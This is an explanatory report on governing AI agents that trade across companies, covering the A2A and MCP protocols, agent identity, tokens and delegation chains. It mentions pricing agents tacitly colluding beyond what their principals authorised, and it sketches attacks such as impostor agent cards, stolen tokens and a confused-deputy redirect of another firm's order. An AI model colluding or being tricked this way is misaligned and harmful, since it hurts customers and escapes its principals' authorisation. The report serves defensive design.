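# AI agents that work across companies: interoperability, auditing and human oversight

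## What changes when AI agents work across company boundaries?

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, observes the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Some are now connecting their agents to those of suppliers, customers and online platforms, so one task can pass through several firms without any single firm controlling all of it.

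The repeating loop separates an agent from other uses of a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system without the loop as an agent. It describes the model as doing the planning, while a program around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and memory. A firm that wants an agent to wait for a person's approval can build that pause into the harness only if the harness is its own.

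Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The deploying organisation runs and governs the agent. Often the two are the same company, but a shopper whose assistant runs on a technology firm's servers is the principal and not the deploying organisation. When one's own agent deals with an agent run by another organisation, that other agent is called a counterparty agent.

The following invented example recurs throughout. A pump manufacturer needs 4,000 bearings by 14 March. Its purchasing manager authorizes a buying agent to spend up to €30,000. The buying agent orders the bearings from a supplier's selling agent, which accepts the order and books a truck through a carrier's delivery agent. The manufacturer has a contract with the supplier but not with the carrier. The manufacturer's staff may not know the carrier's name until the truck arrives.

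Besides sending messages such as the order, agents can affect one another in less obvious ways. The selling agent and the delivery agent might both write to a shared pickup schedule, so that a wrong entry by one changes what the other does. If a second supplier also runs a selling agent, the two may react to each other's listed prices without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues call any such channel a link and argue that linked agents can behave, as a group, in ways that can't be fully predicted from each agent's design. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), starts from the same premise that a system of safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable itself.

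### Three tiers of governance

How much a firm can do about this depends on who else is in the system. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the minimum common governance that binds the interacting agents. A good contract between manufacturer and supplier therefore does not determine the tier if the supplier's agent books a carrier whose agent is not bound by any shared rules.

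In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose the manufacturer runs a stock-planning agent, the buying agent and a warehouse agent. The manufacturer sets their goals and permissions, reads all their logs, tests them together before launch and can switch all of them off. This tier still applies if the manufacturer rents the underlying model from an AI vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the firm and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. Problems still occur, but the organisation responsible for fixing them has the authority to do so.

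The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations let their agents deal with one another under a shared framework of rules and infrastructure that all of them must accept to take part. The participants may negotiate the framework themselves, or a single party such as an online marketplace may set the terms. The framework combines an agreement about obligations, liability and disputes with technical infrastructure such as message formats, identity systems and perhaps shared monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

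The manufacturer gives up a good deal when it moves from the first tier to the second:

- It can no longer look inside the whole system. The supplier's agent has a design, a configuration and a current state that the manufacturer cannot inspect, and each firm's logs stop at its own boundary.
- It can no longer undo things alone. Once the buying agent has committed to the bearings, cancelling takes the supplier's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, and all of these move at human speed.
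- It can no longer test the whole system before using it, unless the other firms agree to bring their agents to a joint test.

Agents also serve different interests when they work across companies. Agents inside one firm may misunderstand each other, but they work for the same owner. A buying agent and a selling agent work for separate companies that both need the sale to go through but want different prices.

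Open environments, the third tier, have no common authority. Suppose the selling agent finds the delivery agent in a public directory, and the two firms have never dealt with each other. The supplier may not know which company operates the delivery agent, or even whether it is dealing with an AI agent. It also lacks the agreed rules and the somebody to complain to that it had in the second tier. Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any counterparty in this tier may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

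Reid and colleagues see two ways for a firm to operate on those terms. It can restrict its agent to a few tools, narrow goals and fixed procedures, which makes the agent less useful. Or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that demonstrably follow the same ones. They call this second approach polycentric governance, and it needs public registries of agents and some way to check reputations. They judge this infrastructure largely immature, and add that the agents it is supposed to vet could attack it.

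Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the second or third tier by choosing to operate there, but they also warn that a firm may wrongly place a system in the first tier because it built the system for human customers or suppliers. If one of those people hands the conversation to an agent, the firm is dealing with a counterparty agent that it never chose to admit. The warning seems the better guide to practice, and the traffic figures below support it.

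### What the firms need

Suppose the buying agent orders bearings and enters 14 March in a field called "deadline", meaning the day of arrival. The selling agent reads it as the day of dispatch. The order is correctly formatted and neither agent gets an error message, but the bearings arrive on 17 March, three days late, and the pump line stands idle. Reid and colleagues single out "deadline" as a field that can mean different things to two companies even when both use the same form. So the first requirement is interoperability, which means that agents built and run by different organisations can not only exchange tasks over a working connection but also understand them in the same way.

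The purchasing manager now wants to know whose mistake caused the delay. The manufacturer's log shows an order for 14 March, the supplier's log shows an order fulfilled on time, and the carrier's log shows a truck that left at the booked time. Each record is accurate, but none is enough on its own to explain the delay. Somebody has to combine the three logs, confirm that they concern the same order, and have grounds to believe that no firm edited its own log afterwards. This is why the agents' work must be auditable, meaning that outsiders can reconstruct what the agents did and on whose authority.

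Or suppose that on 10 March the manager learns that the pump order has fallen through and the factory needs no bearings. The manager can stop the buying agent in seconds, but that doesn't stop the truck delivering the bearings. Human oversight across firms therefore requires that people have a say before an agent makes a commitment that is hard to reverse, and that a decision to stop or change the work can reach the other companies in time. Good records would only have helped the manager work out afterwards how the unwanted delivery happened.

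Reid and colleagues organise their analysis around four governance practices: attribution of outcomes, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. Auditing, as described here, covers attribution and supplies evidence for the other three. Human oversight includes authorisation as well as oversight in their narrower sense, which is people's ability to see, interpret and interrupt what agents do. Evaluation, the check that a system is fit for its purpose, becomes harder for all three requirements once another company owns part of the system.

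In this report, a system is human-aligned if its agents do what their principals authorised and the people accountable for it can understand, change and stop what the agents do. In AI research, "alignment" is often broader and can include whether a system's goals are good for people in general. The definition used here covers only control, and a firm can have excellent control over an agent that harms somebody else.

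If the two suppliers' selling agents watch each other's prices, each can raise its price by a euro, see that the other has matched the rise, and do it again. Both suppliers then earn more and the manufacturer pays more. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses almost exactly this case to illustrate collusion without communication. These agents were arguably not quite faithful, because the suppliers authorised profitable pricing, not collusion. But a faithful agent can also harm the other firm. Suppose a supplier instructs its agent to charge more whenever a customer seems desperate, and the agent infers from the manufacturer's messages that its stock is low and raises its quote. That agent is faithful and fully supervised, yet the manufacturer is worse off. Protection for the other firm has to come from a contract, a shared framework or the law.

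### How common such systems are

Planned connections between different companies' agents exist, but they appear to be rare, and nobody seems to have counted them. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside companies. Firms had many agents but were not connecting them into systems, apart from coding tools that start helper agents of their own. Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation intentionally link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Because they spoke with a selected group, their findings describe the early market but can't be used to estimate what percentage of firms connect their agents.

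Surveys of larger groups are consistent with this, though they too mostly cover agents inside one firm. Inc. Russia reported that in a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, about 15% said their companies used several coordinated agents at scale, while 42% said they were testing a small number. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai said big enterprises were still "looking for singular use cases". A company that has not yet connected its own agents could in principle start by connecting to a supplier's, but that would be an unusual first step.

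Companies also restrict what their agents may do. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (July 2026), every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers limited their agents to looking things up. Such an agent could find the bearings but not order them. By November, PYMNTS found that 89% of large US companies were using agents, but only 20% would let an agent complete tasks with approval or act independently. In a Visa survey from early 2026, described in The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*, 53% of 512 US business decision-makers said they would let agents negotiate prices or terms directly with other agents. That figure is a weak guide to what firms actually do, because the survey asked about willingness and Visa sells payment infrastructure for agents.

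Earlier accounts from engineers are consistent with this. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Of the production agents they studied, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) links that caution to the models' unreliability. Models have improved a great deal since, so the ten-step figure may well be out of date.

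The most quoted adoption figure is the number of organizations that support A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol through which agents hand tasks to each other. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) put it at more than 150 in April, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) gave "over 150" in August. Both also report production use in supply chains and financial services. But an organization can support A2A without using it with another company, and production use can take place within a single company. For example, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon describes using A2A to connect parts of Eon's own assistant.

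There are few named cases of agents from different companies working together. Google Cloud describes Tyson Foods and the distributor Gordon Food Service as building A2A systems through which their agents share product data and sales leads. Google, which created the A2A protocol, gives no figures for how much they share. More often, only one side has an agent. Reid and colleagues cite Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate at scale with suppliers' human negotiators. Freight operators including DHL use agents from HappyRobot to agree rates with carriers, whose side is still largely human. The bearings order goes further than these cases because all three firms have an agent.

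Advertising may be the first industry where AI agents work across company boundaries. Digiday's *58% of ad execs expect agentic buying to hit scale* reports that WPP and Omnicom, two of the largest agency groups, are testing agents that buy advertising space, and that CNN and News UK are building agents to sell it. The 58% figure comes from a 2026 survey of 50 executives by the trade body IAB Europe. Current use is more limited. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports that 38% of the 29 respondents asked about specific tasks selected agentic buying and selling. Of the 47 who answered a question about autonomy, 36 either had no agent system in everyday use or had one that people direct or plan alongside.

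Consumers' agents are advancing faster than any of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made it. Sostav's *Маркетологи не успевают адаптироваться к росту ИИ-агентов* reports that the security company Human Security measured a 157% rise in web traffic from agents between September and October 2026, and that Meta's and OpenAI's agents made about 89% of October's requests. Most of these agents look at products without buying, but more are reaching the checkout. A supplier with only a web shop and a chat window for human buyers may already be dealing with counterparty agents without any shared rules.

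## How do agents from different companies find and understand each other?

Before the buying agent can order bearings, it has to find the supplier's selling agent, learn what that agent offers and send it a request it can process. Two companies can write custom code for this, but they have to write more for every new partner. Open protocols make much of that code unnecessary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

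The bearings order needs both A2A and MCP. The buying agent sends the order to the selling agent through A2A, and the selling agent checks the supplier's stock through MCP. The manufacturer never sees the stock check. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the same arrangement in its appendix on MCP.

The two protocols now overlap more than they did. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes an official MCP extension for long-running jobs. The tool returns a reference number that the agent can use to check progress, supply more input and collect the result later. A supplier could therefore offer its selling agent to customers as an MCP tool. For a simple order, the choice of protocol may depend mainly on which one the supplier already runs.

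### Versions and governance

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The Linux Foundation had just set up the new foundation to host open projects for AI agents, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Anthropic said that the donation would not change MCP's governance, so the project's maintainers still run it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that the current version is named after its release date. McCaffrey, one of the maintainers, writes that servers no longer have to store session data between requests, which makes them easier to run at scale. The maintainers now promise to wait at least twelve months after declaring a feature obsolete before removing it.

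Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged a similar project, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A in August 2025. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. This was the first stable version and is still current. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, as the foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) lists the companies on A2A's technical steering committee as AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

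### One order, step by step

In A2A's terms, the buying agent is the client, because it makes the request, and the selling agent is the server. When the selling agent later books the truck, it becomes the client of the carrier's delivery agent and goes through the same steps.

Every A2A server must have an agent card, a short file in the JSON data format that describes the agent. The usual place for it is a file named agent-card.json in a fixed folder on the company's web domain, so a buying agent that knows the supplier's domain can find the card without help. It can also look in a catalogue of agents, or the manufacturer's staff can enter the card's location by hand. Entering it by hand is probably the best choice for a supplier under contract, because a search could turn up an impostor. The selling agent's card might look like this, with the web address and signature left out:

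```json
{
  "name": "Bearing Sales Agent",
  "description": "Quotes prices for bearings and accepts orders.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "(web address of the selling agent)",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerLogin": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
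  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json", "text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "order-bearings",
    "name": "Order bearings",
    "description": "Takes an item, a quantity and a deadline.",
    "tags": ["bearings", "orders"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{"protected": "...", "signature": "..."}]
}
```

The buying agent uses the skills list to judge whether the supplier's agent can help. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". The supplier writes the description itself and can also keep a longer card for customers who have logged in, for example one that lists rush orders for firms under contract.

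The last field holds an optional digital signature. To make one, the supplier's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that every computer turns the same card into the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. The buying agent's software removes the signature field from the card it received, puts the rest into the same form, and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed even one character of the selling agent's web address.

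A valid signature doesn't prove that the supplier wrote the card, though. A fraudster can write a card in the supplier's name, sign it with a different key and tell the buying agent where to find that key. In the guide's second part, Ghumare likewise says that after checking the signature, the manufacturer still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation that holds the key.

The buying agent must then identify itself. This supplier asks for a bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever holds it. The buying agent obtains the token outside A2A and sends it with every request, and the selling agent must check it every time. The supplier's own rules then determine what that customer may do.

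Now the buying agent can send the order:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{
      "data": {
        "item": "6204 ball bearing",
        "quantity": 4000,
        "deadline": "2027-03-14"
      },
      "mediaType": "application/json"
    }]
  }
}
```

In the role field, "user" means the side making the request, not a human. The message leaves out the €30,000 spending limit because the supplier could use it to set the price.

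The selling agent may answer a simple question with a direct message. For an order it would normally create a task, which is A2A's unit of work, and give it an ID that both agents use from then on. The task then moves through some of these states:

| State | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The order has arrived |
| Working | The agent is processing it | The selling agent is checking stock |
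| Input required | The agent needs more information | It asks which type of seal the buyer wants |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | It needs access to the factory's delivery calendar |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | The selling agent confirms the order |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | The stock database is down |
| Canceled | The task stopped before it finished | The manufacturer withdrew the order in time |
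| Rejected | The agent will not do the task | The supplier doesn't deliver to that country |

Suppose the supplier stocks this bearing with either rubber seals or metal shields. The selling agent changes the task's state to "input required" and asks which type the manufacturer wants. The buying agent replies in a new message with the same task ID, and the work continues.

The buying agent can follow the task by checking its status at intervals, keeping a connection open, or registering a web address where the selling agent sends updates. The last option suits an order that waits hours for warehouse staff to confirm the stock. Ghumare warns developers that, by default, the original request gets no reply until the task ends or needs input. A request for an order that takes hours would probably time out under this setting.

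When the work is done, the selling agent attaches the result, which A2A calls an artifact, in this case an order confirmation with a price and a date. The selling agent marks the task as completed, after which the task accepts no further messages and nobody can cancel it. If the manager wants to call off the order on 10 March, the buying agent has to start a new task that asks the supplier to reverse the old one. Even while a task is running, the A2A specification only requires the server to attempt a cancellation, which may fail.

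### What A2A leaves open

The protocol lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal workings. The buying agent receives a card, a task ID, a series of states and a result, but not the selling agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This is deliberate, because few suppliers would connect an agent that had to reveal their stock levels and pricing rules to customers.

It also means that A2A can't show whether the other agent is competent or honest. A selling agent that mishandles one order in three can publish the same card as one that never makes a mistake. "Completed" is the server's own report, so a selling agent can send it even if nobody has packed the bearings. The manufacturer needs evidence from outside the protocol, such as a delivery receipt, a test order or the supplier's past performance.

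Good developer tools can make it easy to forget that an agent belongs to another company. Microsoft's software presents a remote A2A agent as the same kind of object as a local one, so a team can swap one for the other without rewriting its code. Microsoft's example is a procurement agent that hands purchase requests to a partner team's compliance agent. The code looks the same when the remote agent belongs to a company whose logs, tests and off switch the team can't access. A firm that builds this way needs to mark the company boundary somewhere else, for example with a rule about which agents may receive an order.

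A2A also leaves open what the words in a message mean. The Linux Foundation credits the protocol with "a common semantic model", but in the same press release Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it the "syntactic layer" and says that richer semantics are still to come. Both descriptions are fair, because A2A defines statuses such as "input required" and "rejected" for everyone who uses it but leaves "bearing", "deadline" and "delivered" undefined. It also doesn't specify whether the selling agent should mark an order as completed when the supplier accepts it or when the truck arrives.

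### When the same word means two things

Semantic divergence occurs when two agents use the same word or field with different meanings, as happened with the late bearings in the previous section. A schema, a machine-readable description of the form a message must take, would not have caught that mistake if it only required "deadline" to contain a date.

If two companies use the word "authorised" differently, an agent can commit its company to spending more than a manager intended. Suppose the supplier's order form has a field called "authorised", which the schema requires to be either true or false. The selling agent quotes €29,400 for the bearings and €1,900 for freight. The purchasing manager has told the buying agent that it may spend up to €30,000 on bearings, so the agent checks the €29,400 against that limit and enters "true". The manufacturer uses "authorised" to mean that the agent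 has a budget for this purchase, but the supplier uses it to mean that the customer accepts every charge on the quote and can no longer withdraw. The selling agent confirms the order and books the truck. The next morning the manager finds a binding order for €31,300, which is €1,300 over the limit as the manager understood it.

No software failed in this case, and neither agent lied. A more capable model might have detected the freight charge, but it could not have applied the supplier's definition of "authorised" unless somebody had provided it.

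One remedy is a shared vocabulary, a published list of terms that both companies use in the same way. Business software has had such lists for decades. UN/EDIFACT, the United Nations format for electronic business messages, has separate codes for a requested delivery date and a requested shipment date, and these would have prevented the late delivery. Newer vocabularies are being developed around A2A. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) names the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agent Payments Protocol, which is for authorising payments. A shared vocabulary works well for terms that thousands of firms need, but people have to agree on each definition, and the list may never cover a small supplier's habits.

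The companies can also enforce a stricter schema. If it replaces "deadline" with "arrivalDateAtBuyer", and "authorised" with "acceptedTotalIncludingFreight", the selling agent can automatically reject any message without those fields. In A2A, an agent's card can declare such rules as an extension to the protocol and mark it as required. The agent then refuses clients that don't declare support for it. A stricter schema catches missing and badly formed information, but the supplier's software could still copy the arrival date into its dispatch calendar. Strict schemas also bring back some of the custom work for each partner that A2A was supposed to remove.

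The selling agent can restate the terms before either side commits. It moves the task to "input required" and sends a message such as "We will deliver 4,000 sealed bearings to your factory by 14 March for €31,300 including freight. You cannot cancel after confirming." The buying agent compares this with the manager's instructions, finds the total too high and stops. The restatement has to spell out the consequences, because repeating "deadline: 14 March" would leave the misunderstanding in place. A2A allows this exchange but does not require it.

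Restating the terms is probably the best of the three options for an occasional order, because it adds only one message and needs no prior agreement on vocabulary. It works less well at high volume, where every order gets the same restatement and a wrong assumption in the buying agent's instructions will go uncaught every time. Firms that trade daily should also define the important terms in a schema. None of these remedies will stop a supplier that intends to mislead its customer.

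### Work at other standards bodies

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication among the standards groups than their names suggest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has two groups whose work touches on agents. The AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but not to enforce those preferences. The Web Bot Auth group is working on a way for automated visitors to websites to prove their identity cryptographically. That would help a supplier whose web shop gets visits from shopping agents that have never read its agent card. Both efforts complement A2A, since neither defines how one agent hands a task to another.

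The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group whose subject is closer to A2A's. The group works on how agents discover and identify one another and cooperate across the web. Anyone can join, and its reports are proposals rather than W3C standards.

China has gone furthest towards a separate system. On 26 June 2026 its standards authority announced GB/Z 185-2026, a national series of technical guidance on agent interconnection. SMM's *7 National Standards from the "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection" Series Published* (2026) lists the subjects of the seven parts: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, discovery, interaction and the use of tools. The series therefore covers the subjects of both A2A and MCP, and adds an identity system that neither has. SESEC's *China will Accelerate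 Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the series introduces a domestic protocol, Agent Interconnection Protocols. According to SESEC, a Chinese official said the documents address isolated agents, weak traceability and identity management, and high costs, at a time when there is no international consensus on agent identity.

For now, Chinese companies still use A2A despite the Chinese standard, and some of the best examples of A2A in use come from China.

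### Who actually uses the protocols

Counts of announced support for A2A vary. The Linux Foundation gave a figure of more than 150 organisations, and a week later Google wrote of "over 100 technology companies", though they may have counted different groups. According to Ghumare, the specification's page on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had about 25,000 stars in August, which are bookmarks that any user can add with one click. The Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 new members in early 2026, but a company can join without running any of its software.

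MCP's figures are larger and reflect actual use more closely. A summary of Anthropic's December 2025 announcement, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and Establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded 97 million times a month and sees a structural lead over A2A. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same kit repeatedly. The comparison with A2A is also unreliable, since one agent may need dozens of tools but only a few partner agents. Most of this use doesn't involve other companies' agents, and the figures don't separate an agent that reads its owner's calendar from one that checks a supplier's prices.

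There is less evidence of A2A in production, but it is more relevant. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the AI assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way, which lets a phone's assistant start a message or a call in WeChat. Here agents from different companies really are working together, and the number of phones involved could be very large. But the setting is fairly protected because Huawei controls the platform the apps run on, whereas no company does this for the supplier and the carrier in the bearings example.

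The reports of production use in supply chains and finance don't give the number of deployments, their volume or the share that crosses company boundaries. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support A2A on their cloud platforms, which makes it easier to try but doesn't show how much companies use it.

### Fragmentation and lock-in

A company that adopts A2A today may still have to deal with more than one language. Version 1.0 changed the message format so much that software for the earlier version, 0.3, cannot read it without help. *A2A Connector Release Notes* shows that MuleSoft, whose software connects business systems, moved to 1.0 only in August 2026. *A2A Protocol*, Vectara's documentation for its agents, still describes cards and messages in version 0.3. The official developer kit for JavaScript reached 1.0 in July, four months after the specification did. China's protocol adds another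 language for any manufacturer with suppliers there.

Lock-in can also come from the services around the protocol. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents, so each company has to build or buy its own catalogue. If the manufacturer buys the catalogue, the identity system and the monitoring from one cloud provider, it may struggle to leave that provider even though every message follows an open standard. Google acknowledged part of this problem when it donated A2A, listing agent identity, delegated authority, governance policy, security and reputation as areas that still needed open standards.

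A2A's supporters have a good answer to concerns about the message format. IBM merged its protocol into A2A, and MCP and A2A now sit in the same foundation. Direct competitors share A2A's steering committee, so no single vendor can change the protocol to suit its products. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) makes the commercial case that common standards let businesses mix agents from different providers without building each connection themselves. The version problem is also manageable, because a server can list both 0.3 and 1.0 on its card and the official kits include a mode that handles the older format.

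This answer is much weaker on catalogues and identity. The Linux Foundation's plans for A2A include bringing together the separate efforts to build a registry, but a company that has to choose a catalogue now cannot rely on that work yet. If the manufacturer moved its buying agent to another cloud provider, its A2A messages would still work, but its supplier catalogue and identity settings might not. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by keeping its list of approved suppliers, and its definitions of terms such as "deadline", in files it controls.

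## How can one company check who an agent is and what it may do?

On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its online store. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

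Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use a stored password without seeing it. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that, according to Meta, Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and a monitoring agent approves whatever it sends online. The companies could both be right, because Meta's assurances are about how safely Muse handles a password, while Amazon also wants to know when an agent is using one.

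Amazon has a commercial motive too. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the advertisements. As of 25 November, Meta and Amazon were discussing a deal but had not reached one.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in each web request. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. A fraudster's bot could send the name of Meta's agent, Muse, and Muse can shop without sending any name, as it does now. So even if Meta complied, Amazon could not confirm from the text alone that a request came from Muse.

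US courts have only partly settled whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has refused. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, under federal and California laws against computer intrusion. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that stays pending appeal kept it from taking effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the user's computer, which exchanges data directly with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the agent was "a tool, not a person". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon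 Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September.

The ruling covers only the intrusion laws, so it doesn't give agents a general right to enter. The court said Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, relies on contract law. Muse might also fare worse than Comet. Meta says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, and if that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta's own equipment connects to Amazon. National Law Review lists such direct contact between servers among the facts that could change the outcome.

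A company that receives a request from an agent needs answers to four separate questions. For the bearings order, the supplier should get these answers:

- Which software is calling? The manufacturer's buying agent, and not an imitation of it.
- Which organisation runs it? The pump manufacturer.
- For whom does it act? The purchasing manager.
- What may it do? Order 4,000 bearings at the agreed price.

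A password identifies only the principal. When Muse logs in as a customer, Amazon learns whose account is in use, but not that software is using it, whose software it is, or whether the customer wanted it to buy a toaster or only to compare prices.

### Identity, tokens and keys

Engineers already have ways to give identities to running programs, which they call workloads. One is SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to software. The manufacturer's identity service first checks that the program requesting an identity is the buying agent, for example by looking at which machine it runs on and which code started it. It then issues a credential with the agent's name, the name of the manufacturer's trust domain and an expiry time. A trust domain is the set of systems whose identities one authority issues and vouches for. The supplier can check the credential's signature with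 the manufacturer's public key to confirm the identity of the software and the organisation behind it. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing standards for workloads that interact across trust domains.

Permissions usually come from OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. When the user agrees, an authorisation server issues a token, a signed statement that the app attaches to its requests. MCP already uses OAuth, and the bearer token in the previous section's order would normally be an OAuth token as well. A token for the buying agent might contain these fields:

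```json
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "aud": "supplier-selling-agent",
  "scope": "bearings.order",
  "exp": 1803902400,
  "act": {"sub": "buying-agent"},
  "cnf": {"jkt": "(fingerprint of the agent's key)"}
}
```

The "iss" field names the server that issued the token, "sub" the person for whom the agent acts, and "aud" the recipient that should accept it. The token allows its holder to order bearings until noon UTC on 1 March 2027, which "exp" gives in seconds since the start of 1970. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) requires credentials to identify the agent and its principal separately in this way, so that a supplier can set rules for both and attribute an order to the right person.

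The supplier's systems may not accept a token from the manufacturer's server, a problem OAuth addresses with token exchange. In King and colleagues' design, the buying agent sends its token to a gateway, which exchanges it through an authorisation server for one that is valid in the supplier's domain and contains only the permissions needed there. If another agent later takes over part of the work, a further exchange can put that agent in the token's "act" field and nest the buying agent inside that entry, so that the token lists every agent that has acted so far.

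A plain bearer token works for anybody who copies it. The "cnf" field prevents this by tying the token to a private key that never leaves the agent. With each request, the agent signs a small proof covering the address it is calling and the time, and the supplier checks the proof against the key's fingerprint in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce the proof. This method, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), doesn't help if the thief takes over the agent, because the thief can then make it sign anything.

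### Passing authority along a chain

These tools work well when one agent calls one service. The bearings order has more steps. Suppose the manufacturer has agreed to pay for the truck directly, so the supplier's selling agent needs authority to book freight at the manufacturer's expense, and it passes part of that authority to the carrier's delivery agent. The result is a delegation chain:

| Who receives authority | From whom | What it may do | Freight limit | Valid until |
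|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | Purchasing manager | Order bearings and book freight | €2,000 | 14 March |
| Selling agent | Buying agent | Book freight to the factory | €2,000 | 5 March |
| Delivery agent | Selling agent | Reserve one truck to the factory | €1,900 | 2 March |

Each step keeps the authority the same or narrows it, a rule known as attenuation. The delivery agent cannot order bearings, and it cannot spend €2,500 on a faster truck even if the selling agent asks it to.

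The carrier's booking system has to enforce this, because it is the relying party, the system that receives the request and decides whether to honour it. If it reserves a truck and bills the manufacturer for a booking that nobody there authorised, the carrier may not get paid. But the carrier has no contract with the manufacturer and took no part in the earlier steps.

Checking only the agent's permissions would not be enough. Suppose the supplier's selling agent serves 200 customers and may change the delivery address of any order. A dishonest customer's agent asks it to redirect order 7731, which belongs to the pump manufacturer. The supplier's order system accepts the request because the selling agent may change addresses, and the bearings go to the wrong firm. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on another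 person's property. The order system should also have checked whether the customer behind the request owned order 7731.

Giving each agent all of its principal's permissions would be a mistake, because the buying agent could then do everything the purchasing manager can do, including approving invoices, and so could anyone who took control of the agent.

### Seven requirements

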